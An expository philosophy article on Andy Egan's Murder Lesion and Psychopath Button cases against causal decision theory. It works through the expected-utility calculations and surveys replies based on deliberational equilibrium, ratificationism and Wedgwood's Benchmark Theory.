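# Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory: Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button

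## Egan's two cases and his argument

According to causal decision theory, a philosophical theory of rational choice, a person should choose the act she expects to cause the best results. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), the philosopher Andy Egan described two imaginary choices in which, he argued, following the theory would be irrational. In Murder Lesion, a woman wonders whether to shoot a rival. In Psychopath Button, a man wonders whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. In both cases, choosing the act is evidence that it will turn out badly. Defenders of the theory have answered Egan in several ways, and other philosophers have tried to write a better rule.

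### Two ways to weigh an act

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a credence. For example, if she has credence 0.3 that a gamble will yield a utility of 10 and credence 0.7 that it will yield 0, its expected utility is 3. Causal decision theory (CDT) and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), differ over which credences to use as weights.

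Egan states both rules in terms that he takes from David Lewis. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. For someone who cares only about staying dry, one such hypothesis is that she will stay dry if she takes her umbrella and get wet if she leaves it at home. Another is that she will stay dry either way. Write K for a dependency hypothesis, A for an act, c for the agent's credence and v for the value she places on an outcome. The two rules are then:

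EDT: value of A = Σ c(K|A) v(KA)

CDT: value of A = Σ c(K) v(KA)

Each sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses. The term v(KA) is the value of doing A if K is true, and c(K|A) is the agent's credence in K conditional on her doing A. The formulas differ only in that EDT conditions the credence on the act. Under EDT, the best act is the one that the agent, or a friend with her interests at heart, would be happiest to learn she had done. Under CDT, she assesses every option with the same credences about the causal set-up, so an act does not rank higher for being a good sign.

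The Smoking Lesion case moved many philosophers towards CDT. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but only because a certain condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smoking makes no further difference to the chance of cancer, either for people who have the condition or for people who lack it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer.

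Egan gives no figures for this case, but invented ones can show how EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer −100, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.4 if she smokes and 0.1 if she abstains. EDT gives smoking a value of 1 − 40 = −39 and abstaining a value of −10, so she should abstain. CDT uses the same credence in cancer, p, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 1 − 100p and abstaining −100p, so she should smoke whatever p is, because smoking is always worth 1 more.

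Egan thinks Susan clearly should smoke. Abstaining would not help rid her of the condition. It would spare her bad news, and Lewis called choosing for that reason "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure in a stranger setting. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both. If the predictor is right nine times in ten and utility goes by dollars, EDT values taking only the opaque box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. CDT values taking both at 1,000 more than taking one, because her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. CDT's recommendation is easier to accept in medical cases like Susan's,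 but many people think the agent in Newcomb's problem should take only the opaque box. Paul Weirich, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, calls this the most common objection to CDT.

### Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button

Egan had himself become a causal decision theorist because of examples like the Smoking Lesion, and he built his own cases from similar materials.

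Mary is debating whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. If she shoots and hits, things will go very well for her. If she shoots and misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about attempts on his life and reacts badly to them. If she doesn't shoot, her life will remain tolerable. Mary has practised at the range, her gun is reliable and Alfred is a large, slow target, so she thinks it very likely that she would hit him if she shot. She is also fairly confident that she will not shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and spoils their aim when they fire. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

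The two relevant dependency hypotheses are that Mary would hit if she shot and that she would miss if she shot. Egan sets the utility of a hit at 10, of a miss at −10 and of refraining at 0. He stipulates only that Mary's unconditional credence that she would hit is above 0.5, and that her credence in this conditional on shooting is below 0.5. He derives the second condition from the poor record of people who shoot. If Mary shoots, and it is true that she would hit if she shot, then she does hit. So, conditional on shooting, her credence that she would hit cannot be higher than her credence that she does hit, which is low.

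Some illustrative credences make the conflict easy to see. Suppose Mary's credence that she will shoot is 0.2. Her credence that she would hit is 0.2 conditional on shooting and 0.9 conditional on refraining. Then:

c(would hit) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

CDT value of shooting = 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × (−10) = 5.2

Value of shooting, conditional on shooting = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6

Refraining is worth 0 in every case. So according to CDT, Mary should shoot, even though she would expect shooting to be worse than refraining if she learned that she was going to shoot. Her unconditional credence of 0.76 is high largely because she doubts that she will shoot. Most of it comes from the possibility that she refrains, in which case she probably has no lesion and never tests her skill.

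In Psychopath Button, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Egan, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. He very strongly prefers living in a world with psychopaths to dying.

Egan leaves the numbers open. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, supplied some, calling the agent Johnny. Pressing is worth −100 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and refraining is worth 0. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, but it is 0.9 conditional on his pressing and 0 conditional on his refraining. For these figures to fit together, his credence that he will press has to be about 0.011, so he starts out nearly certain that he will leave the button alone. The values are:

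CDT value of pressing = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

Value of pressing, conditional on pressing = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

(Arntzenius mistakenly prints the second figure as −80.) CDT again favours the act by a wide margin, even though Paul's credence that pressing would kill him, conditional on his pressing, is 0.9.

EDT does well here because it values shooting and pressing at their conditional values, −6 and −89, which are both below 0. Egan does not return to EDT, however, because it still gives what he regards as the wrong answer about Susan, so each theory goes wrong in its own set of cases.

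### The argument

Causal theorists had argued from the Smoking Lesion that EDT has irrational consequences and so cannot be the correct theory. Egan turns the same form of argument on CDT:

1. No correct theory of rational decision implies that an irrational act or policy is rational.
2. It is irrational for Mary to shoot, and irrational for Paul to press.
3. CDT implies that Mary should shoot and that Paul should press.
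4. So CDT is not the correct theory of rational decision.

Egan supports the second premise by appealing to intuition. He asks readers to set their theoretical commitments aside, imagine themselves in Mary's or Paul's place, and consider whether they would think themselves irrational for holding back. He also offers the general principle that it is irrational to choose the option you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome. He says that in these cases CDT amounts to a policy of doing that.

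Egan points out in a note that the principle has exceptions. An act that will probably turn out badly can still be worth doing if the unlikely good outcome is good enough. Suppose a hit were worth 50 to Mary instead of 10. Shooting would then be worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2 even conditional on her shooting, and it would not be irrational. The break-even point is 40, well above Egan's figure of 10.

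It is harder to say what it means to "confidently expect" an outcome. Before Mary decides, her credence that she would hit is 0.76, so she does not expect shooting to cause the worse outcome. She expects that only on the supposition that she shoots. The principle therefore counts against shooting only if her expectations about an act should take into account the evidence that doing it would give her. Egan thinks they should. He regards CDT as an attempt to make precise the slogan "do what you expect will bring about the best results", and he thinks it fails because its formula holds the agent's initial credences about the causal set-up fixed. Some defenders of CDT reject his third premise. In their view, the theory does not commit Mary to acting on her initial credences, because she can keep deliberating and her credences will change as she does.

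Egan concedes that intuitions about Murder Lesion are less firm than those about Psychopath Button. Some of the people he asked had no clear sense that Mary would be irrational to shoot, while nearly all clearly sensed that Paul would be irrational to press the button. Egan thinks both cases succeed, but his argument needs only one, so readers who don't share the intuition about Murder Lesion would still have to answer Psychopath Button.

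He adds two further kinds of case, which he thinks show the fault more clearly. Suppose you have a time machine and are convinced that there is a single timeline which no traveller can change. You want to save a document that burned with the library of Alexandria. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. If you are unsure which you will do, you may well be confident that you would succeed if you tried to prevent the fire, given your equipment and your many able accomplices. Yet you know that the fire happened, and so you know that any attempt to prevent it will fail. Egan calls it irrational to pursue a plan you know will fail when you have a better one. He argues that CDT cannot deliver this result because it ranks options using unconditional credences, which leave that knowledge out.

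In the other kind of case, an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. It is sensible to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but not to poison the neighbours' dogs in the hope of escaping the bite. The point doesn't depend on certainty. The more reliable you think the oracle is, the worse an idea it is to try to avoid the bite.

These examples are more exotic than the main two, and more complicated because the agent has information about how things will turn out before she chooses. Lewis wrote in 1981 that such cases were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Dmitri Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022) that foreknowledge poses no new threat to CDT. If he is right, the time traveller and the oracle add little to the case against CDT, but Mary and Paul have no foreknowledge, so their cases have to be assessed separately.

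Egan offers no theory to replace CDT, though he says he wishes he had one. He examines an obvious candidate, a rule based on ratifiability, and rejects it.

### Why neither option is stable

An option is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that you have decided on it. The term comes from Richard Jeffrey, who introduced ratifiability as an addition to EDT; Weirich and William Harper later gave it a causal form. To test an option, you suppose that you have decided on it, adjust your credences in the dependency hypotheses to fit, and use the adjusted credences to value all the options. If another option does better, the one you tested is not ratifiable.

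Whichever option Mary supposes she has decided on, she would do better to take the other. Refraining is worth 0 in either case. If she supposes that she has decided to shoot, shooting is worth −6, so she would do better to refrain. If she supposes that she has decided to refrain, her credence that she would hit is 0.9, which makes shooting worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so she would do better to shoot. This calculation treats a decision as the same evidence as the act itself. Paul is in the same position. If he supposes that he will refrain, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks like a certain gain of 10.

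| Credences used | Value of Mary's shooting | Value of Paul's pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present credences (CDT) | 5.2 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision to act | −6 | −89 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision to refrain | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The intuition that Paul should not press the button is strong. But as the refraining row shows, if he has resolved not to press it, then according to CDT he has excellent reason to press. Anyone who says that refraining is the only rational choice is therefore defending an option that is itself not ratifiable.

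In Egan's cases, leaning towards any option makes another look better, a condition philosophers call decision instability. The Smoking Lesion and Newcomb's problem do not have this instability. However sure Susan becomes that she will smoke, smoking still comes out ahead by 1. Smoking is therefore ratifiable, as is taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Unstable problems were known before 2007. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed one, Death in Damascus, in 1978, in one of the founding papers of CDT. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, takes it as the model for the whole class. In the problem, Death tells a man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. He knows that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if the book lists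 the city he is in. If he thinks the book lists Damascus, Aleppo is the better choice. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, which makes Damascus better. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo becomes better again.

Nothing favours one city over the other in the Damascus story, so it is hard to object that CDT sends the man to the wrong one. The worry is that CDT never gives a stable recommendation. Mary and Paul each have a safe option worth 0 whatever the facts are, and a dangerous option that is itself a sign of disaster. Most people have a definite view about which they should take, so Egan could make the stronger complaint that CDT gives the wrong answer. Reed Richter had already used instability against CDT in the 1980s, with versions of the Damascus story in which a small cost of travel makes staying slightly better.

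Egan also tied CDT's problem to the best argument for CDT, the counterexamples to EDT. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a forum summary of the paper, highlights his claim that a systematic change can turn any counterexample to EDT into a counterexample to CDT. Comparing Susan with Mary gives an idea of how. Susan's condition harms her equally whether or not she smokes, so she loses nothing by disregarding what smoking would reveal about it. Mary's lesion harms her only if she shoots, by spoiling her aim, and choosing to shoot would be evidence about whether she is likely to hit.

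## The reply that a causal agent must deliberate before acting

Egan's calculations use the credences that Mary and Paul have before they think about what to do. Several philosophers reply that both should deliberate before acting on those credences. Once Paul notices that pressing looks best, he has reason to expect that he will press, and therefore reason to worry that he is a psychopath. He should take that into account before deciding whether to press.

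### Arntzenius on foreseeable regret

Arntzenius has no strong intuition that Paul should refrain. He can imagine a causal theorist insisting that Paul should press, since pressing is a sign of psychopathy but does not cause it. He is bothered that Paul can foresee regretting whatever he decides. He proposes a maxim, named after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien", that a rational person cannot foresee regretting their own decision.

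To support the idea behind it, he imagines a friend who starts with your credences and utilities and then learns something more. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you how to act, and surely you should take his advice. If your later self has learned more than you know now, she is in the same position as the friend, so you should trust her assessment too.

Paul breaks the maxim whichever option he decides on, because the other then looks better. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not break it, because she still prefers her choice after making it.

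Arntzenius's remedy is deliberational decision theory, in which Paul changes his mind gradually. Arntzenius takes the model of deliberation from a 1990 book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At each stage, the agent calculates the current expected utility of every act and the value of the "status quo", which is the average of those utilities weighted by her credences that she will do each act. She then becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the acts whose expected utility is above the value of the status quo, and less confident that she will do those whose expected utility is below it.

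Paul starts with a credence of about 0.011 that he will press. Pressing is worth 8.9, refraining 0 and the status quo about 0.1, so he raises his credence in pressing a little. He keeps his credences conditional on each act fixed, which means that his credence in being a psychopath is always 0.9 times his credence in pressing. It therefore rises too, and when he values pressing again the figure is lower. These are some of the points he might pass through:

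| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 8.9 |
| 0.050 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 0.090 | 0.081 | 1.09 |
| 0.101 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.120 | 0.108 | −1.88 |

If he overshoots, as in the last row, pressing looks worse than refraining and he lowers his credence again. He has no reason to move only when the two acts are worth the same. Write p for his credence that he will press and q for his credence that he is a psychopath:

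value of pressing = −100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 110q

This is 0 when q = 1/11. Since q = 0.9p, p is then 10/99, or about 0.101. At these credences Paul is in deliberational equilibrium, meaning that taking account of the current utilities no longer changes his credences. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 for q and 10/110 for p, but pressing would still have a utility of 1 at those credences, so the figures here are corrected.)

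At least one such equilibrium exists if the acts and states are finite in number and the agent's updating rule is continuous. Arntzenius derives this from Brouwer's theorem, which implies that a continuous map from the set of possible credences to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. He adds that an ideally rational person would be in equilibrium all along, because she would never have had the wrong credences. He uses the step-by-step account of deliberation only to show that the equilibrium exists.

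Equilibrium does not settle whether Paul presses. Arntzenius borrows the idea of a mixed decision from game theory, where it usually means a decision to do each of several acts with a certain probability. Paul could make such a decision by letting a device with adjustable chances choose for him. But people seldom have such a device, and if Paul had one he would face a different problem, with a separate option for every setting of the device. So Arntzenius tentatively suggests that to make a mixed decision is just to have certain credences about your own acts when you finish deliberating. On this view, Paul's mixed decision consists in being 10/99 confident that he will press.

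Arntzenius calls this view "odd, to say the least", because it turns decision theory from a theory of which acts are rational into a theory of which credences to have about your acts. On this view, decision theory does not settle whether it would be irrational for Paul to press, which was Egan's question. Arntzenius is not happy about resorting to mixed decisions, but he accepts them because they deal with instability and connect decision theory with game theory. If all the players in a game start with the same credences, treat one another's acts as uncorrelated and know one another's updating rules, their deliberational equilibria are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

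### Joyce's principle of full information

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, also sends the agent to an equilibrium, but he continues to assess acts, and he thinks CDT required the deliberation all along. In his view Egan overlooked the difference between evaluating an act and being ready to do it. Joyce states a principle for each:

- **Current Evaluation:** at any time, evaluate your acts by their causal expected utility, using the credences you have at that time.
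- **Full Information:** act on those evaluations only if your credences take in all the evidence that is freely available to you and relevant to what your acts are likely to cause.

He compares Mary to a blackjack player who has a seven showing and has not yet looked at her other card. She should stand if her cards total 17 or more and take another card otherwise. Without looking, she puts the chance of 17 or more at 0.4, so taking another card has the higher expected payoff. Her estimate is reasonable, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at the card first without penalty.

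Mary can also learn something for nothing, namely that shooting currently looks best to her. Joyce gives the case definite numbers and makes Alfred a despot. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those who lack it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and refraining 0. If Mary knows only this, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, her credence that she will shoot is 0.24, and:

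value of shooting = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

She believes she is free to do whatever she judges best. So when she learns that shooting is worth 2, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. Her credence in the lesion is 0.16/0.24 = 2/3 conditional on shooting, and 0.04/0.76 = 1/19, or about 0.053 (Joyce prints 0.055), conditional on refraining. One updating rule that Joyce gives as an example would raise her credence in shooting from 0.24 to 0.252. If she keeps the two conditional credences fixed, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.207 and the value of shooting drops to 1.7.

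She should go on adjusting until shooting is worth no more than refraining. With q now standing for her credence in the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 40q, which is 0 when q = 0.25. Joyce's argument needs only this figure, and he leaves the details of the updating rule open. If the conditional credences do stay fixed, her credence p that she will shoot comes out as follows:

(2/3)p + (1/19)(1 − p) = 1/4, so p = 9/28, or about 0.32

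Joyce also considers a version in which the agent's inclination to shoot is no evidence about whether she has the lesion. A chance device in her brain switches to the lesion state one time in five at the moment of choice. Shooting is then worth 2 however confident she becomes that she will shoot, and according to CDT she should shoot. Joyce thinks this is the right answer, because her situation is equivalent to having a healthy brain and a gun that misfires one time in five. If he is right, CDT favours shooting outright only where shooting is a good bet.

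He blames Newcomb's problem for the habit of calculating with initial credences. Taking both boxes is better by the same amount whatever is in the opaque box, so it doesn't matter there whether the agent has finished updating, but in Murder Lesion it does. Attending to this evidence doesn't turn CDT into EDT either. Mary uses the single credence of 0.25 to value both acts, whereas under EDT she would value shooting as if she were certain to shoot and refraining as if she were certain to refrain.

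At equilibrium both acts are worth 0, so neither is better. Joyce writes, "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do!" Mary may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin to decide.

### Whether foreseen regret rules out an act

Mary still knows that she will regret her choice. Given the conditional credences above, shooting will seem worth −16.7 once she has irrevocably decided to shoot, and 7.9 once she has irrevocably decided to refrain. Both decisions are irrational by Piaf's maxim, but Joyce rejects the maxim in this form.

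Foreseen regret often counts against an act. Joyce's example is a person about to eat a very hot pepper for the first time, when an expert tells her that she will be sorry. She now expects the pepper to be horrible, which lowers the expected utility of eating it. According to Joyce, foreseen regret matters only when it lowers the present value of the act in this way.

Mary's regret does not, because she has already allowed for it. Suppose that she is sure to decide on one act or the other, with the equilibrium credences 9/28 and 19/28. The value she now puts on shooting is the average of the values she would put on it after each decision:

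9/28 × (−16.7) + 19/28 × 7.9 = 0

If she marked shooting down again because she would regret it, she would be counting the same consideration twice. She also doubts that the regret would be deserved. She would be right to regret shooting only if she has the lesion (credence 0.25), and right to regret refraining only if she lacks it (credence 0.75). But she would lose 30 units of utility by mistakenly shooting and only 10 by mistakenly refraining, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way.

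This side of the dispute seems better to me. Arntzenius's example of the well-informed friend supports the principle that your present valuation of an act should equal the average of the valuations you expect to have later. Mary satisfies that principle exactly. The stronger demand, that she never choose an act she knows she will regret, needs a separate argument.

### Acting before equilibrium

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. In what he calls the Simple Response, the theory ranks an agent's acts at every moment using the credences she has at that moment. It ranks shooting higher when Mary starts deliberating, and refraining higher once she leans towards shooting and begins to suspect she has a lesion. Each ranking is correct for its time, and later ones take account of new evidence. On this account, Egan's mistake is to hold CDT to its first ranking after Mary's credences have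 changed.

Armendt also suggests that people share Egan's intuition because they imagine Mary about to shoot, conclude that she probably has the lesion, and stop there. If they then imagined her settled on refraining, they would have to conclude that she is probably a good shot.

Unlike Joyce, Armendt does not require Mary to reach equilibrium. She may have to act before she finishes deliberating, in which case she should do whatever looks best by her current credences. (Armendt expects Joyce to agree when the drawbacks of further thought are serious enough.) She may not even need to calculate the equilibrium. If she can see that her deliberation would end in a tie, she can choose either option. This makes the theory much easier to use, but it concedes more to Egan. If Paul has to act while his credence that he is a psychopath is still 0.01, the Simple Response favours pressing by 8.9 rather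 than merely allowing it. Armendt finds that acceptable given what Paul believes then, but anyone who shares Egan's intuition presumably will not.

### An objection to mixed decisions

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argued that Arntzenius's theory depends on miscalculating the value of a mixed decision as the average value of the acts it combines. At equilibrium, pressing and refraining are both worth 0, so by that method pressing with probability 10/99 should also be worth 0.

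Plommer gives a counterexample to this kind of averaging. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a coin to decide whether they will be both cats or both dogs. An even bet of $100 on Tim's species is fair, whichever side you take. Then a friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. This combines two fair bets, but you would be certain to lose, because the fact that selects your bet also determines the result.

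Paul's mixed decision has the same defect. If he presses, he is probably a psychopath, whether or not he got there by way of a mixed decision. Using Arntzenius's conditional credences, his chance of pressing as a psychopath is 1/11 and his chance of pressing safely is 1/99, so:

value of the mixed decision = 1/11 × (−100) + 1/99 × 10 = −9.0

Plommer's own figures are slightly different and give about −4.3. With either set of figures, once Paul has settled on the mixture, he would rather just press or just refrain, so he would still regret the mixed decision. The calculation would fail if he could decide by rolling a die that was unrelated to his mental health. Plommer answers that his pressing would then no longer be evidence that he is a psychopath, and the case would not be Egan's.

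This seriously weakens the hope of acting without regret, but it affects Joyce's view less. If the act that results from a mixture is still a sign of the lesion, he was wrong to permit every mixture. But his claim that Mary may shoot or refrain doesn't depend on mixtures, and Plommer tentatively accepts his account of the equilibrium credences.

Carrying out either act still raises a problem. If Paul sees his hand moving towards the button, his credence that he will press rises above 10/99, and refraining becomes the better option. Joyce answers that if Paul can still revoke his choice, he will return to equilibrium, and if he can't, he has to choose using his equilibrium credences because he has no others. Plommer finds it implausible that Paul's credences would stay at equilibrium until the choice was irrevocable. Otherwise, Paul goes through with an act he has come to think is the worse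 option, and Plommer is uneasy about that too.

### Ahmed's charge that this is no longer CDT

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed treats the appeal to deliberation as an alternative to CDT and argues that it fails. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz sets out Ahmed's argument and answers it.

Call Paul's button A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence of psychopathy. If the choice is between B and doing nothing, everyone can agree that Paul should press B. If he must press either A or B, then according to CDT he should press A, because the psychopaths die either way and A saves him the fee. So A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing. Ahmed concludes that a causal theorist has to say that A is better than doing nothing, and so that Paul should press it.

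Schwarz replies that the value of pressing a button depends on what else Paul could do. He sets the utility of pressing A at −90 for a psychopath and 10 for anyone else, and the utility of pressing B one point lower in each case. In the forced choice between A and B, Paul expects to press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing A is worth about −90. In the original problem, he can either press A or do nothing. If only psychopaths press, he ends up 90% confident that he will do nothing, and pressing A is worth 0. With all three options open, his credences are the same, and pressing B is worth −1. Ahmed's chain of reasoning fails at that step, because pressing B is no longer better than doing nothing.

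The answer works, but it makes Paul's preferences intransitive across separate choices: he takes B over nothing and A over B but does not prefer A to nothing. Someone who thinks a rational person's preferences between pairs of options must be transitive will object. Schwarz can point out that Paul's beliefs about himself differ in each choice, and that a change of belief is an ordinary reason for a change of preference.

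Ahmed also asks how Paul could be 90% confident that he will refrain if he is indifferent between the two acts, and whether he has given up his agency. Schwarz mentions an agent who is indifferent between two haystacks, resolves to take one, and can then be confident about which she will take. The comparison seems weak to me, since her confidence comes from having decided, and Paul would leave the equilibrium if he decided to refrain. Schwarz also suggests that when an agent cannot rationally settle on either act, some process below conscious reasoning selects one. This suggestion fits Paul's case better. He would then control how undecided he is, but have only probabilistic control over what his hand does.

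Whether this still counts as CDT is partly a matter of labels. Armendt, who defends CDT, also regards the requirement to reach equilibrium as an addition to it. In Joyce's favour, nobody thinks that a blackjack player who bets before looking at her card refutes the rule of maximising expected utility.

### The theory still permits pressing

Joyce's reply implies that CDT permits Mary to shoot and Paul to press, but requires neither act. Joyce accepts this even when the evidence is extreme. He imagines that at equilibrium 99.9% of people with the lesion would shoot, and only 0.1% of people without it. A woman who shot would then be about 99.7% likely to have the lesion, and shooting would be worth −29.9 on the supposition that she did it. Joyce still says that she may shoot. He argues that people who shoot almost always miss, but people who refrain almost always pass up an excellent chance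 to kill Alfred, and that the two considerations balance.

Many people who share Egan's intuition will not accept that pressing and refraining are equally rational for Paul, because they think pressing is irrational. Egan could weaken his third premise to say only that CDT permits Paul to press. His conclusion would still follow if pressing is irrational.

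## Revised rules: ratificationism and benchmark theory

Anyone who thinks Paul would be irrational to press the button needs a rule that forbids it, and the appeal to deliberation does not provide one. Other philosophers have looked for a new rule that forbids pressing but keeps the causal theorist's answers about Susan and Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing only ratifiable options

The oldest candidate rule, which predates Egan's paper, is to choose only ratifiable options. Jeffrey proposed it to help EDT with Newcomb's problem, where taking only the opaque box has the higher evidential value but taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, presents the rule as a way for people who calculate in Jeffrey's evidential terms to reach the acts that a causal calculation favours. Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, discusses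 conservative revisions of EDT, meant to give the causal theorist's answers while keeping the theory's evidential spirit.

In Egan's cases, this simple ratificationism permits Mary and Paul to do nothing, because none of their options is ratifiable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, added mixed strategies, which can be ratifiable when no simple act is. For Paul, the candidate is Arntzenius's mixed decision. If his pressing would still be a sign of psychopathy, Plommer's objection applies and the mixture is not ratifiable either. If it would not, the mixture is ratifiable but leaves Paul some chance of pressing, and Egan wanted a rule that excludes pressing altogether.

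### Lexical ratificationism

Egan therefore considers a two-step rule. If any options are ratifiable, the agent should choose the one among them with the highest evidential value. If none are, the agent should choose the option with the highest evidential value overall. Egan calls this rule lexical ratificationism because ratifiability always takes priority over evidential value.

The rule handles all the main cases so far. Smoking is Susan's only ratifiable option, so she smokes, and the agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes for the same reason. Mary does not shoot. Paul does not press the button, because he has no ratifiable option and refraining has a higher evidential value (0) than pressing (−89).

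The second step is less attractive in an example that Schwarz uses against EDT in *Back to ratificationism?* (2014). A near-perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box, and you may open one of them. If she predicted that you would open the black box, it contains $2 and the white box contains $1,000,000. If she predicted that you would open the white box, it contains $1 and the black box contains $1,000. Neither option is ratifiable, so lexical ratificationism falls back on EDT and favours the black box, which will probably yield $2, while opening the white box would probably yield $1. But as you reach for the black box, you are almost certain that the white box contains $1,000,000. Schwarz thinks that choosing the black box looks just as irrational as taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

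Egan rejected the rule because of a different example, from the philosopher Anil Gupta, that Egan calls the Three-Option Smoking Lesion. A person can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Most cigar smokers and most cigarette smokers have a medical condition that would make the other product better for them and abstaining much worse. Most people who abstain are best off abstaining.

Egan's example has no figures, but Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), gives payoffs for a puzzle with the same structure that Skyrms published in 1984. Applied to smoking, they look like this:

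| | Condition of people who abstain | Condition of cigar smokers | Condition of cigarette smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoke cigars | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Smoke cigarettes | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose that whatever she chooses, she becomes certain that she has the matching condition. If she decides on cigars, they are worth 9 to her but cigarettes would be worth 10, so cigars are not ratifiable. Cigarettes are not ratifiable for the same reason. If she decides to abstain, abstaining is worth 1 and either kind of smoking 0. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option, and lexical ratificationism requires it. Egan finds this plainly wrong, because someone who decides on cigars or cigarettes may have reason to switch to the other but has no reason to give up smoking. He concludes that such cases defeat every form of ratificationism.

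In *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), Chappell defends the ratificationist answer. The evidence about the agent's condition has to come from her final decision, because if a mere leaning towards cigars were enough, she could notice it and choose cigarettes instead. If ratificationism persuades her to abstain, her decision is strong evidence that abstaining is best for her. Egan replied that a theory of rational choice should also apply to other people's decisions, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker she ought to have abstained when she probably has a condition that would have made abstaining harmful.

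Chappell is right that a person who abstains loses nothing by it, because in her condition smoking would be worth 0. But ratificationism also requires someone who is undecided to abstain. If she thinks the three options are equally likely, each kind of smoking is worth 19/3, or about 6.3, and abstaining is worth 1. If she splits the rest of her credence evenly between cigars and cigarettes, abstaining looks best only once she is about 90% confident that she will abstain. It is hard to see why she should make herself that confident.

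Schwarz suggests a way to save the test. He argues that, strictly speaking, a deliberating agent chooses among states of mind, including being undecided between two acts. If the smoker is evenly undecided between cigars and cigarettes, she thinks the two smokers' conditions equally likely. Each way of smoking is then worth 9.5, abstaining is worth 1, and her indecision is ratifiable. Her indecision is also worth more than abstaining, so a rule that picks the best ratifiable option selects it.

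This proposal also faces Plommer's difficulty. If the act she finally performs still matches her condition, being undecided is worth only 9, and she would do better to choose either act outright. Schwarz himself has doubts about the proposal when an agent dislikes leaving things open or will be punished by someone for indecision. The proposal also doesn't give Egan's verdict on Paul, because Paul would end up undecided about the button.

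### Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), Wedgwood abandons ratifiability and changes what an agent measures. He draws on a scene in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf answers that people can only decide what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood reads "the time" as everything about the situation that an agent cannot affect. Since she cannot choose between a kind world and a harsh one, it does not matter to her decision which she is in. Her decision depends on how her options compare with one another in whichever world is actual.

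CDT already respects this principle. If every option became $1,000,000 better in one state, all the causal expected utilities would rise by the same amount, so their order would stay the same. EDT violates the principle, because an act that is stronger evidence for that state would gain more expected utility. According to Wedgwood, people who take only the opaque box make this mistake by comparing $1,000,000 in one state with $1,000 in another.

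Wedgwood agrees with EDT, however, that an agent should use credences conditional on each act, and he supports this with an analogy from belief. Consider the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". Your evidence might make it almost certain, yet it would be irrational to believe it, because it would become false if you did. So when deciding whether to believe a proposition, you should use its probability on the assumption that you believe it.

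His theory, which became known as Benchmark Theory, combines the two ideas. Each state K has a benchmark b(K). In the simplest version, this is the average value of the available options in that state. The agent scores an act by how far it exceeds or falls short of the benchmark:

score of A = Σ c(K|A) × [v(KA) − b(K)]

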